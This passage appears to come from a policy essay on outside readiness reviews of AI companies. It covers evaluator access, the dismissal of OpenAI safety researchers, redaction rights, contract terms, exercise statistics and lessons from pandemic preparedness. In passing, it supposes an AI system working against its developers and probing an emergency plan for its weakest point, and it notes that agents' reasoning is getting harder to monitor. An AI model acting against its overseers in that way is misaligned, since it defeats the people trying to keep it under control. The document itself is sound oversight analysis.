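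Access to employees is more delicate because it involves their jobs. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. According to Boise State Public Radio, if anyone else approaches Apollo, its assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI can reasonably say that it needs to know where confidential information is going, but the most useful witness in a readiness review may be a night-shift engineer who was left off the list. That engineer may not come forward if the company will be told first. According to Reuters, another measure under discussion in October was to have company employees watch embedded evaluators as they worked, which would make private interviews very difficult.

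### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Korbak, in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was that he had been warning for months that AI agents' reasoning was getting harder to monitor.

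Balesni's account is similar. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders would now think they could be next.

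OpenAI rejects this version. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said there was a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It added that it forgives good-faith mistakes and has never fired anyone for raising concerns. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, had reported that the alleged offence involved giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

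Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who gives away its secrets, and it would be unfair to assume OpenAI has no evidence just because it hasn't published any. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, but the three researchers consider the November programme a retreat from what Sam Altman had promised.

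The effect on a future review may be much the same whoever is right. Suppose an assessor asks an OpenAI engineer why nobody called Australia in August. The engineer knows that OpenAI fired the man who used to answer METR's questions but doesn't know which answer, if any, led to the firing, so the safest course is to say as little as possible.

A company could reduce this fear by writing down, before the review starts, what employees may tell an assessor and whom to ask when they are unsure. It could also agree to have an outside lawyer examine the file whenever it dismisses someone who has helped the assessor. The lawyer could keep the details private and report only whether the evidence supported the company's reason. Such a report would have given OpenAI a better answer to its critics than a statement they had to take on trust.

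### Redaction and control of conclusions

A company has good reasons to keep some details out of a public report, such as how to get past a model's safeguards or which entrance to a data centre has no guard. But a contract clause that lets it remove these details may also let it remove the assessor's opinion that it responds too slowly, which it has no comparable right to do.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check METR's post only for confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, and that it is very reasonable for developers to check for accidental disclosure of secrets. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, although it called it an excellent step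 forward. METR could publish what it thought because OpenAI chose not to use its full rights, and a company with a more embarrassing result to hide might choose differently.

Pressure can also affect a report without any veto. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They say that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also say that some of their drafting and editing decisions reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. The worry is understandable, since one harsh report could deprive the public of several later ones, and they deserve credit for admitting it. But if assessors always reason this way, companies will get gentler reports without having to ask for them.

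The companies' positions were still changing in the autumn. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

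Anthropic's distinction has some logic, since a new evaluator is more likely to misread unfamiliar data. But an experienced company can point out a new evaluator's errors without having a right of approval. New evaluators also have the least power to refuse a company that asks for that right.

A year earlier, most companies had kept more control. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and xAI let outside evaluators publish after a company review that could lead to redactions. OpenAI let them publish freely about tests run after a model's public release, but required approval for results from before the release. Google DeepMind paid its outside evaluators, did not name them, and had its own staff write the reports using their results. Readers of such a report can't know whether the evaluators would have reached the same conclusion.

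Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has better terms. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. SecureBio has a similar rule for all its work. It says a developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, while SecureBio keeps control of the analysis and writing.

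Another of Apollo's terms would be a serious problem in a readiness review. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip, and if OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Suppose, though, that a safety officer tells an assessor, "I would never stop a training run without calling the chief executive first." The assessor couldn't confirm this from logs, which don't record what people are afraid to do. If OpenAI declined to attest to it, the public would learn only that the assessor had heard something it couldn't repeat. A better rule would let the assessor publish what several employees independently told it, without naming them, and let the company add its reply.

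Transluce has a different restriction. It can't publicly share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those are the models that a readiness plan most needs to cover, though OpenAI may have sound commercial reasons for the restriction.

When the company and the assessor disagree about a redaction, a third party should decide. An opinion piece in Financial Express suggests an independent reviewer with security expertise, and Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration. The third party could ask whether the passage would help a thief, an attacker or a rival. A description of how to disable an alarm would help an attacker, but the fact that OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about a breach would help none of them, even if OpenAI might have preferred to leave it out.

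A company should see a draft of the report so that it can show where the assessor made a mistake, such as misreading a time zone and getting a response time wrong by eight hours. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping a record of the company's comments and, where appropriate, including them in the final version, so that readers can see the objections and how the auditors dealt with them.

### People who change sides

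The people best able to assess an AI company have often worked for one. Some still own shares they can't easily sell, because many AI companies aren't listed on a stock exchange. Others may hope for a job there later. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with regulators who go to work for the firms they once oversaw. They also cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives made findings more favourable to management.

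Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods, during which former employees can't audit the company they left and auditors can't work for a company they have just examined. A long period would exclude many of the few people with the right skills, so they suggest that recent employees could do a narrow technical job under someone else's direction but not lead the audit. Lead auditors would not directly own shares in the company, and everyone else involved would disclose any they own. A public register could list these ties.

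The lead auditor might also have to sign the findings personally. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that signatures improve financial audits. A signature would also make it harder for a respectable outsider to lend their name to work done by former employees.

A company may also try to buy the whole organisation. OpenAI was reportedly interested in Goodfire, which is said to have turned it down. An assessor whose owners might sell it to the company under review has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if no offer has been made. The open letter's rule on ownership would apply only after the sale, so a contract would have to cover the negotiations too.

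### Minimum contract terms

AI companies usually negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each assessor, and some don't name their assessors publicly. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms so that companies can't shop for the assessor who asks for least. The terms below would suit a readiness review and combine Brundage and colleagues' safeguards, the open letter's conditions, and what worked in Gujarat.

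| Subject | Minimum term | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | An outside body picks the assessor from a list of qualified teams, and the company can object only in writing, because of a conflict of interest or a security risk | The company hires whoever is most lenient |
| **Payment** | The outside body holds the full fee before work starts and pays it whatever the findings | The assessor softens its report to make sure it gets paid |
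| **Other business** | The assessor has no other significant business with the company during the review or for an agreed time afterwards | A bad finding costs the assessor sales elsewhere, as it could have cost Wackenhut a guard contract |
| **Scope** | The review covers the whole readiness plan, and the assessor can follow a problem wherever it leads | The company keeps the weak part of its plan out of the review |
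| **Records** | The company gives a written reason for each refusal, and the assessor can publish a list of refusals | The assessor judges the company on an incomplete set of records without readers knowing |
| **Employees** | The assessor can interview any employee in private, and an outside lawyer examines any dismissal of somebody who has helped | Staff keep quiet to protect their jobs |
| **Conclusions** | The assessor writes its own conclusions and publishes them by a fixed date, after the company has had a chance to correct facts | The company delays or rewrites an unwelcome finding |
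| **Redactions** | The company can ask to remove specific confidential details, an independent reviewer settles disputes, and the report marks every cut | The company uses secrecy to hide embarrassment |
| **Staff movement** | The lead assessor owns no shares in the company and can't join it for an agreed period, and the assessor discloses any talks about a sale | Reviewers protect their investments or their next job |
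| **Checking** | A second team repeats a random sample of the work | Careless or dishonest work goes unnoticed |
| **Early ending** | If the company stops the review, the assessor can publish what it has found so far | The company cancels the review when it starts to go badly |

Anthropic's October arrangement with METR already includes some of these terms, but Anthropic itself chose METR. Companies will probably resist outside selection more than any other term, because it means giving access to assessors they might not have chosen.

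The two sides could also agree to drop a term once it became inconvenient. A small assessor that wants to be invited back may not insist on its contractual rights. Publishing the terms before the review begins, except for details that would help an attacker, would at least let outsiders ask why the promised list of refusals isn't in the report.

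## Whether a yearly review can be relied on

An assessor who gets all of those contract terms can still produce a report that is out of date by the time people read it. If the length of task that AI systems can finish on their own doubles about every four months, in line with recent estimates, it will be eight times as long by the next yearly review. METR's corrected time horizon for GPT-5.4 was about six hours, and eight times that is 48 hours, more than a normal working week. Even if each doubling took seven months, the length would more than triple in a year.

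Reviews also take time to publish. METR's review of Anthropic's August report came out almost four months after the date it covered, which is nearly long enough for one doubling at this pace.

Much of what a readiness review finds doesn't go out of date this quickly. For example, whether a safety officer answers the phone at night doesn't depend on what the newest model can do. But if Larkfield AI, the invented company, needs an hour and a half to shut down an agent, a more capable agent may do far more damage in that time. The plan's time limit could therefore become too long even if Larkfield's staff respond as quickly as before.

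### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose a mix of periodic, event-triggered and automated checks. Under their proposal, most of a readiness review, including incident response and security, would take place once or twice a year. A release or incident would trigger an extra review, and a training run could too.

They also want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the finding would lapse, or carry less confidence, until somebody rechecked it. Under a similar rule in aviation, an organisation must apply to amend its certificate if its activities change so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

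One finding at Larkfield was that engineers can complete a shutdown 18 minutes after the order. It would lapse if the company moved its agents to a new data centre, but Larkfield could renew it by timing one shutdown there. The finding that the safety officer would act alone would lapse when either the officer or the chief executive left.

Deciding which changes should invalidate the findings is harder. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be to matter, but Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on similar thresholds for AI. They also warn auditors against overreacting, and if every software update invalidated the findings, no findings would last long. If the company decides, it has a reason to conclude that very few changes count. The contract could instead name events that an outsider can verify, such as the first day staff use a new model, the appointment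 of a new safety officer, or any incident that affects another organisation.

Governance can also change several times between yearly reviews. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between late February and early July 2026. A full review once a year therefore seems a reasonable minimum, provided that changes in between trigger smaller reviews. The three years usual between tests of European banks would be much too long, because that period would contain nine doublings, a 512-fold change, if the trend lasted.

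### How much three exercises can show

Assessors can run only a few full exercises in each review, so they may miss a serious weakness even if their timing is good. Suppose a weakness shows up in a share *p* of the emergencies that a company might face. Assessors who pick one scenario at random will miss it with probability 1 − *p*. If they pick *k* scenarios independently, the chance that they find it at least once is:

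1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a weakness shows up in one emergency in ten, assessors who run three exercises have only about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of seeing it.

| Share of emergencies that expose the weakness | 1 exercise | 3 exercises | 10 exercises | 29 exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 50% | 88% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| **10%** | 10% | 27% | 65% | 95% |
| **1%** | 1% | 3% | 10% | 25% |

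Finding one weakness also gives little assurance that no others remain. If a company has five weaknesses that each show up in a tenth of emergencies, independently of the others, three exercises have a 79% chance of revealing at least one. But on average they reveal only 1.4 of the five, so a company that fixed everything in the report would still have an average of 3.6 left.

A clean record is weak evidence too. A company that fails a share *q* of emergencies will pass *n* exercises in a row with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the exercises can't rule out at 95% confidence:

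*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After three clean exercises in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on the company's failure rate is 63%, because a company that failed 63% of the time would still pass three in a row about once in twenty attempts. The company's actual failure rate is not necessarily close to this limit. After ten clean exercises in a row, the limit is 26%, and getting it down to 5% would take 59.

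The calculations assume that assessors draw scenarios at random from all the emergencies the company might face, that one result doesn't affect another, that the failure rate stays the same, and that assessors recognise a failure when they see it. Real exercises don't fully meet any of these assumptions. Three exercises with the same safety officer partly test the same person three times, and a company that holds one exercise a year will have different staff and models well before the tenth. A clean record will therefore usually be weaker evidence than calculated.

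Small tests can be repeated often enough to give a larger sample. Larkfield could call the safety officer on duty at a random time each week. If somebody answered all 52 calls in a year, the upper limit on the share of calls that go unanswered would fall below 6%. The calls would interrupt a few nights and wouldn't show whether the officer was willing to stop a system, but they would make one common failure much less likely.

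### Scenarios chosen to break the plan

A red team reads the plan, looks for its weakest point and builds a scenario around it, rather than picking scenarios at random. If the assessors learn that Larkfield's safety officer always consults the chief executive, they can run the exercise while the chief executive is on a flight. They might find a one-in-ten weakness at the first attempt, so the formula understates what a skilled team can do, though nobody can say by how much.

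Choosing scenarios this way makes a failure harder to interpret. If Larkfield fails two out of three exercises that assessors designed to defeat it, it may still handle most ordinary emergencies well. But a thief, or an AI system working against its developers, would also look for the weakest point, so hand-picked scenarios are more realistic for those threats.

A clean result depends on the red team's skill as well as the company's. A poor team may design three easy scenarios and believe they are hard. Assessors could add some scenarios drawn at random from a shared catalogue and report those results separately. Pooled across several companies, these results would give a rough failure rate for the industry, though not for any one company.

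### High scores before COVID-19

There have been too few AI emergencies to show whether companies that do well in reviews also handle them well. Public health has more cases to compare, but they are countries, which differ from companies in many ways.

In the autumn of 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

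*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared these scores with COVID-19 results up to 15 May 2020 in 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. In a combined ranking of cases, deaths, testing and recoveries, the United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. New Zealand, 35th in the world on the index, came first. The early data were rough and included a recovery rate of 124% for New Zealand. Outbreaks had also had much less time to develop in some countries than in others.

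Agreement between assessors didn't make the scores more useful. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reports a correlation of 0.82 between the index and World Health Organization (WHO) evaluations of countries' preparedness, but both corresponded poorly with early COVID-19 death rates. Two assessors of an AI company could agree just as closely because they both read the same documents.

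Later studies corrected for two problems with the early comparisons: well-prepared countries tend to count their deaths more completely and to have older populations. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows the effect of each correction, 300 days after each country's first reported case. Each 10% increase in the index score was associated with a reported death rate about 3% higher. After researchers adjusted for missing data, the rate was about 7% lower, and after they also adjusted for age, it was about 10% lower. The last result was barely statistically significant, and the other two were not.

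The relationship between scores and death rates also depended on timing. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom, higher scores went with higher death rates early in the pandemic. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates.

The most favourable of the large studies is *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023). It uses excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected, for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. It divides each country's excess deaths by the deaths the country would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. After adjustment for national income, a score five points higher on the index went with a ratio 0.21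 lower. The main analysis used the index's 2021 edition, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

The relationship disappeared when the researchers used excess-death estimates from the WHO or The Economist instead. Some of them worked for NTI, which helped create the index, as the GHS Index website acknowledges. They still published the contrary results and reported that the United States ranked 41st of 57 high-income countries on their adjusted measure.

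Ledesma and colleagues found no statistically clear link between deaths and a country's score for exercising its response plans, while higher scores for emergency planning were weakly linked to fewer deaths. This doesn't show that exercises are useless, because the index relies on public information, which is probably a better guide to whether an exercise took place than to how good it was.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) gives less support to the index. Across 177 countries, preparedness scores had no meaningful association with either infection rates or the share of infected people who died, after adjustment for under-reporting, age, income and other factors. Infection rates were lower where people trusted the government and one another, and where there was less corruption.

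Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*. Countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. They suggest that the index mostly measures a country's general strength. However, a real effect is also harder to detect in smaller groups, so preparedness may still have helped.

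The early finding that countries with higher preparedness scores did worse probably resulted largely from differences in how countries counted deaths and how old their populations were. But the evidence that high scores predicted fewer deaths is still weak and depends on whose death estimates one uses.

Incident counts at AI companies have a similar problem. OpenAI searched its records and told more than 100 organisations about incidents, while a company that never searched would have had none to report. Assessors therefore shouldn't treat a low number of incidents as a sign of readiness. They could test their own judgement by writing down how long they expect each step of a response to take, then comparing those estimates with the actual times when the company next handles real alerts. If the estimates are poor, readers should give the assessors' other conclusions less weight.

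### A rehearsal seven months before the pandemic

From 13 to 16 August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists carried a new strain of influenza out of China, and forecasters expected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

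The exercise exposed serious weaknesses in the country that was about to come first in the index. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the department was supposed to lead the government's response but had no mechanism for assigning tasks to other departments. It would need more than $10 billion in new funding immediately. The country couldn't make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and imports wouldn't fill the gap. States didn't know how to request supplies, and schools closed at different times, which confused people.

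Some of the problems were much smaller. Many state press officers missed a series of conference calls because the federal organisers didn't have their contact details, so Larkfield's out-of-date contact list is a realistic failure.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report*, which contains these findings, is dated October 2019, five months before the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. HuffPost, citing an investigation by The New York Times, reported that the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons.

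Some of the fixes could not have been ready in time. No one could have built a mask industry in five months, and HHS needed Congress for new money. But officials could have collected the missing phone numbers in a few days. The final report asks those involved to turn solutions into written policies and plans, yet some of its recommendations are mild. One, which has no deadline, is that HHS "should consider publishing a strategy" for handling states' requests for supplies.

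The public couldn't press for action either, because HHS restricted the report to people who needed to know its contents. HHS released it in September 2020, only after somebody filed a freedom of information request. An AI company that keeps its findings equally private could neglect them in the same way, and it wouldn't face such a request.

### Starting before the method is ready

Nobody has shown that a readiness review predicts performance, so a company could reasonably ask why it should pay for one yet. Holden Karnofsky gives the best reply in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, although he was discussing companies' own safety practices, not outside reviews. He argues that mature risk management for AI could take decades to develop. Some questions may be unanswerable until dangerous systems exist. A nuclear regulator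 can calculate the risk of damage to a reactor core, but nobody has case studies of an AI system far more capable than today's.

He recommends that companies develop safety practices the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, noticing what goes wrong and improving it. He accepts that early versions will be vague and poorly justified. He thinks critics would often do more good by asking how frequently a company revises its framework, and whether it lists and eventually resolves the open questions, than by attacking the lack of rigour.

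For readiness, this means a company should call its safety officer at 2 a.m. this month, without waiting for a validated scoring system. If nobody answers, the company has learned something useful, even though the test is crude.

A software company soon hears from customers when a product fails, but a company with a bad emergency plan may get no feedback for years, so it can revise the plan repeatedly without improving it. Exercises could supply some of that feedback. The number of revisions is a poor measure of improvement by itself, because a revision may weaken a company's promises, as when Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025. A better measure is the number of revisions that fixed an identified problem.

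The opposite worry is false assurance. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing could turn into "a checkbox exercise", and Scholl's example of rating agencies shows the risk when customers rely on a lenient grade. A company that passed one easy exercise could tell investors and officials that outsiders had reviewed its readiness, and they might then ask fewer questions than if there had been no review.

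Both concerns are reasonable, and assessors can address much of the second through what they publish. An early review should give no overall score or certificate. It should describe the scenarios, response times and problems found, and list the parts of the plan that nobody tested. A company would find it much harder to advertise "Staff shut down one system in 88 minutes, in one exercise" than "ready for AGI".

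### What a company should have to do after a bad finding

Crimson Contagion produced accurate findings that nobody had to act on. A company should therefore agree to the consequences of a bad finding before the review begins, while it doesn't know what the assessors will find. No standard sets these consequences for AI companies, but a workable one could use the three grades from the Larkfield exercise, in which a critical failure is one that could make the plan fail by itself.

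| Grade of finding | Immediate step | Limits until the retest | Fix and retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical** | Tell the board the same day and start temporary protection | Stop any activity that depends on the broken step, unless the temporary protection covers it | Fix within 30 days, and assessors run a new exercise within 90 |
| **Major** | Name a responsible manager within a week | Don't extend the activity to more capable models | Fix within 90 days, and assessors check it in an exercise or from records |
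| **Minor** | Name a responsible manager within a month | None | Fix before the next yearly review, when assessors check a sample |

The limits should match the problem. If nobody could reach the safety officer at night, the company could stop running internal agents overnight, or pay a qualified officer to stay in the building until the retest, rather than stop all its research. A rule that shut the whole company down would put great pressure on assessors to call every problem minor. The American nuclear regulator graded failed mock attacks leniently even without such a drastic penalty.

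The company may think a finding is wrong or that the proposed fix would make things worse. Its board should be able to reject a recommendation by giving its reasons in writing, and the assessors should be able to publish those reasons. If the finding is critical, the board would also have to propose another fix and let the assessors test it.

Some problems will be outside the company's control, as the lack of funding was outside HHS's. An AI company can't make a government agency check its mailbox more often, but it can ask for a phone number that somebody answers at night. If the agency won't provide one, the company should assume that a warning may go unread for two days and plan to contain the damage without help.

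The next yearly review should begin with the previous list of findings. If a problem the company reported as fixed has returned, the assessors should raise its severity by one grade. The company should publish how many findings are past their deadlines, without details that would help an attacker. If any overdue finding is critical, the assessors should tell the regulator, where there is one, and withdraw any earlier conclusion that depended on the fix.
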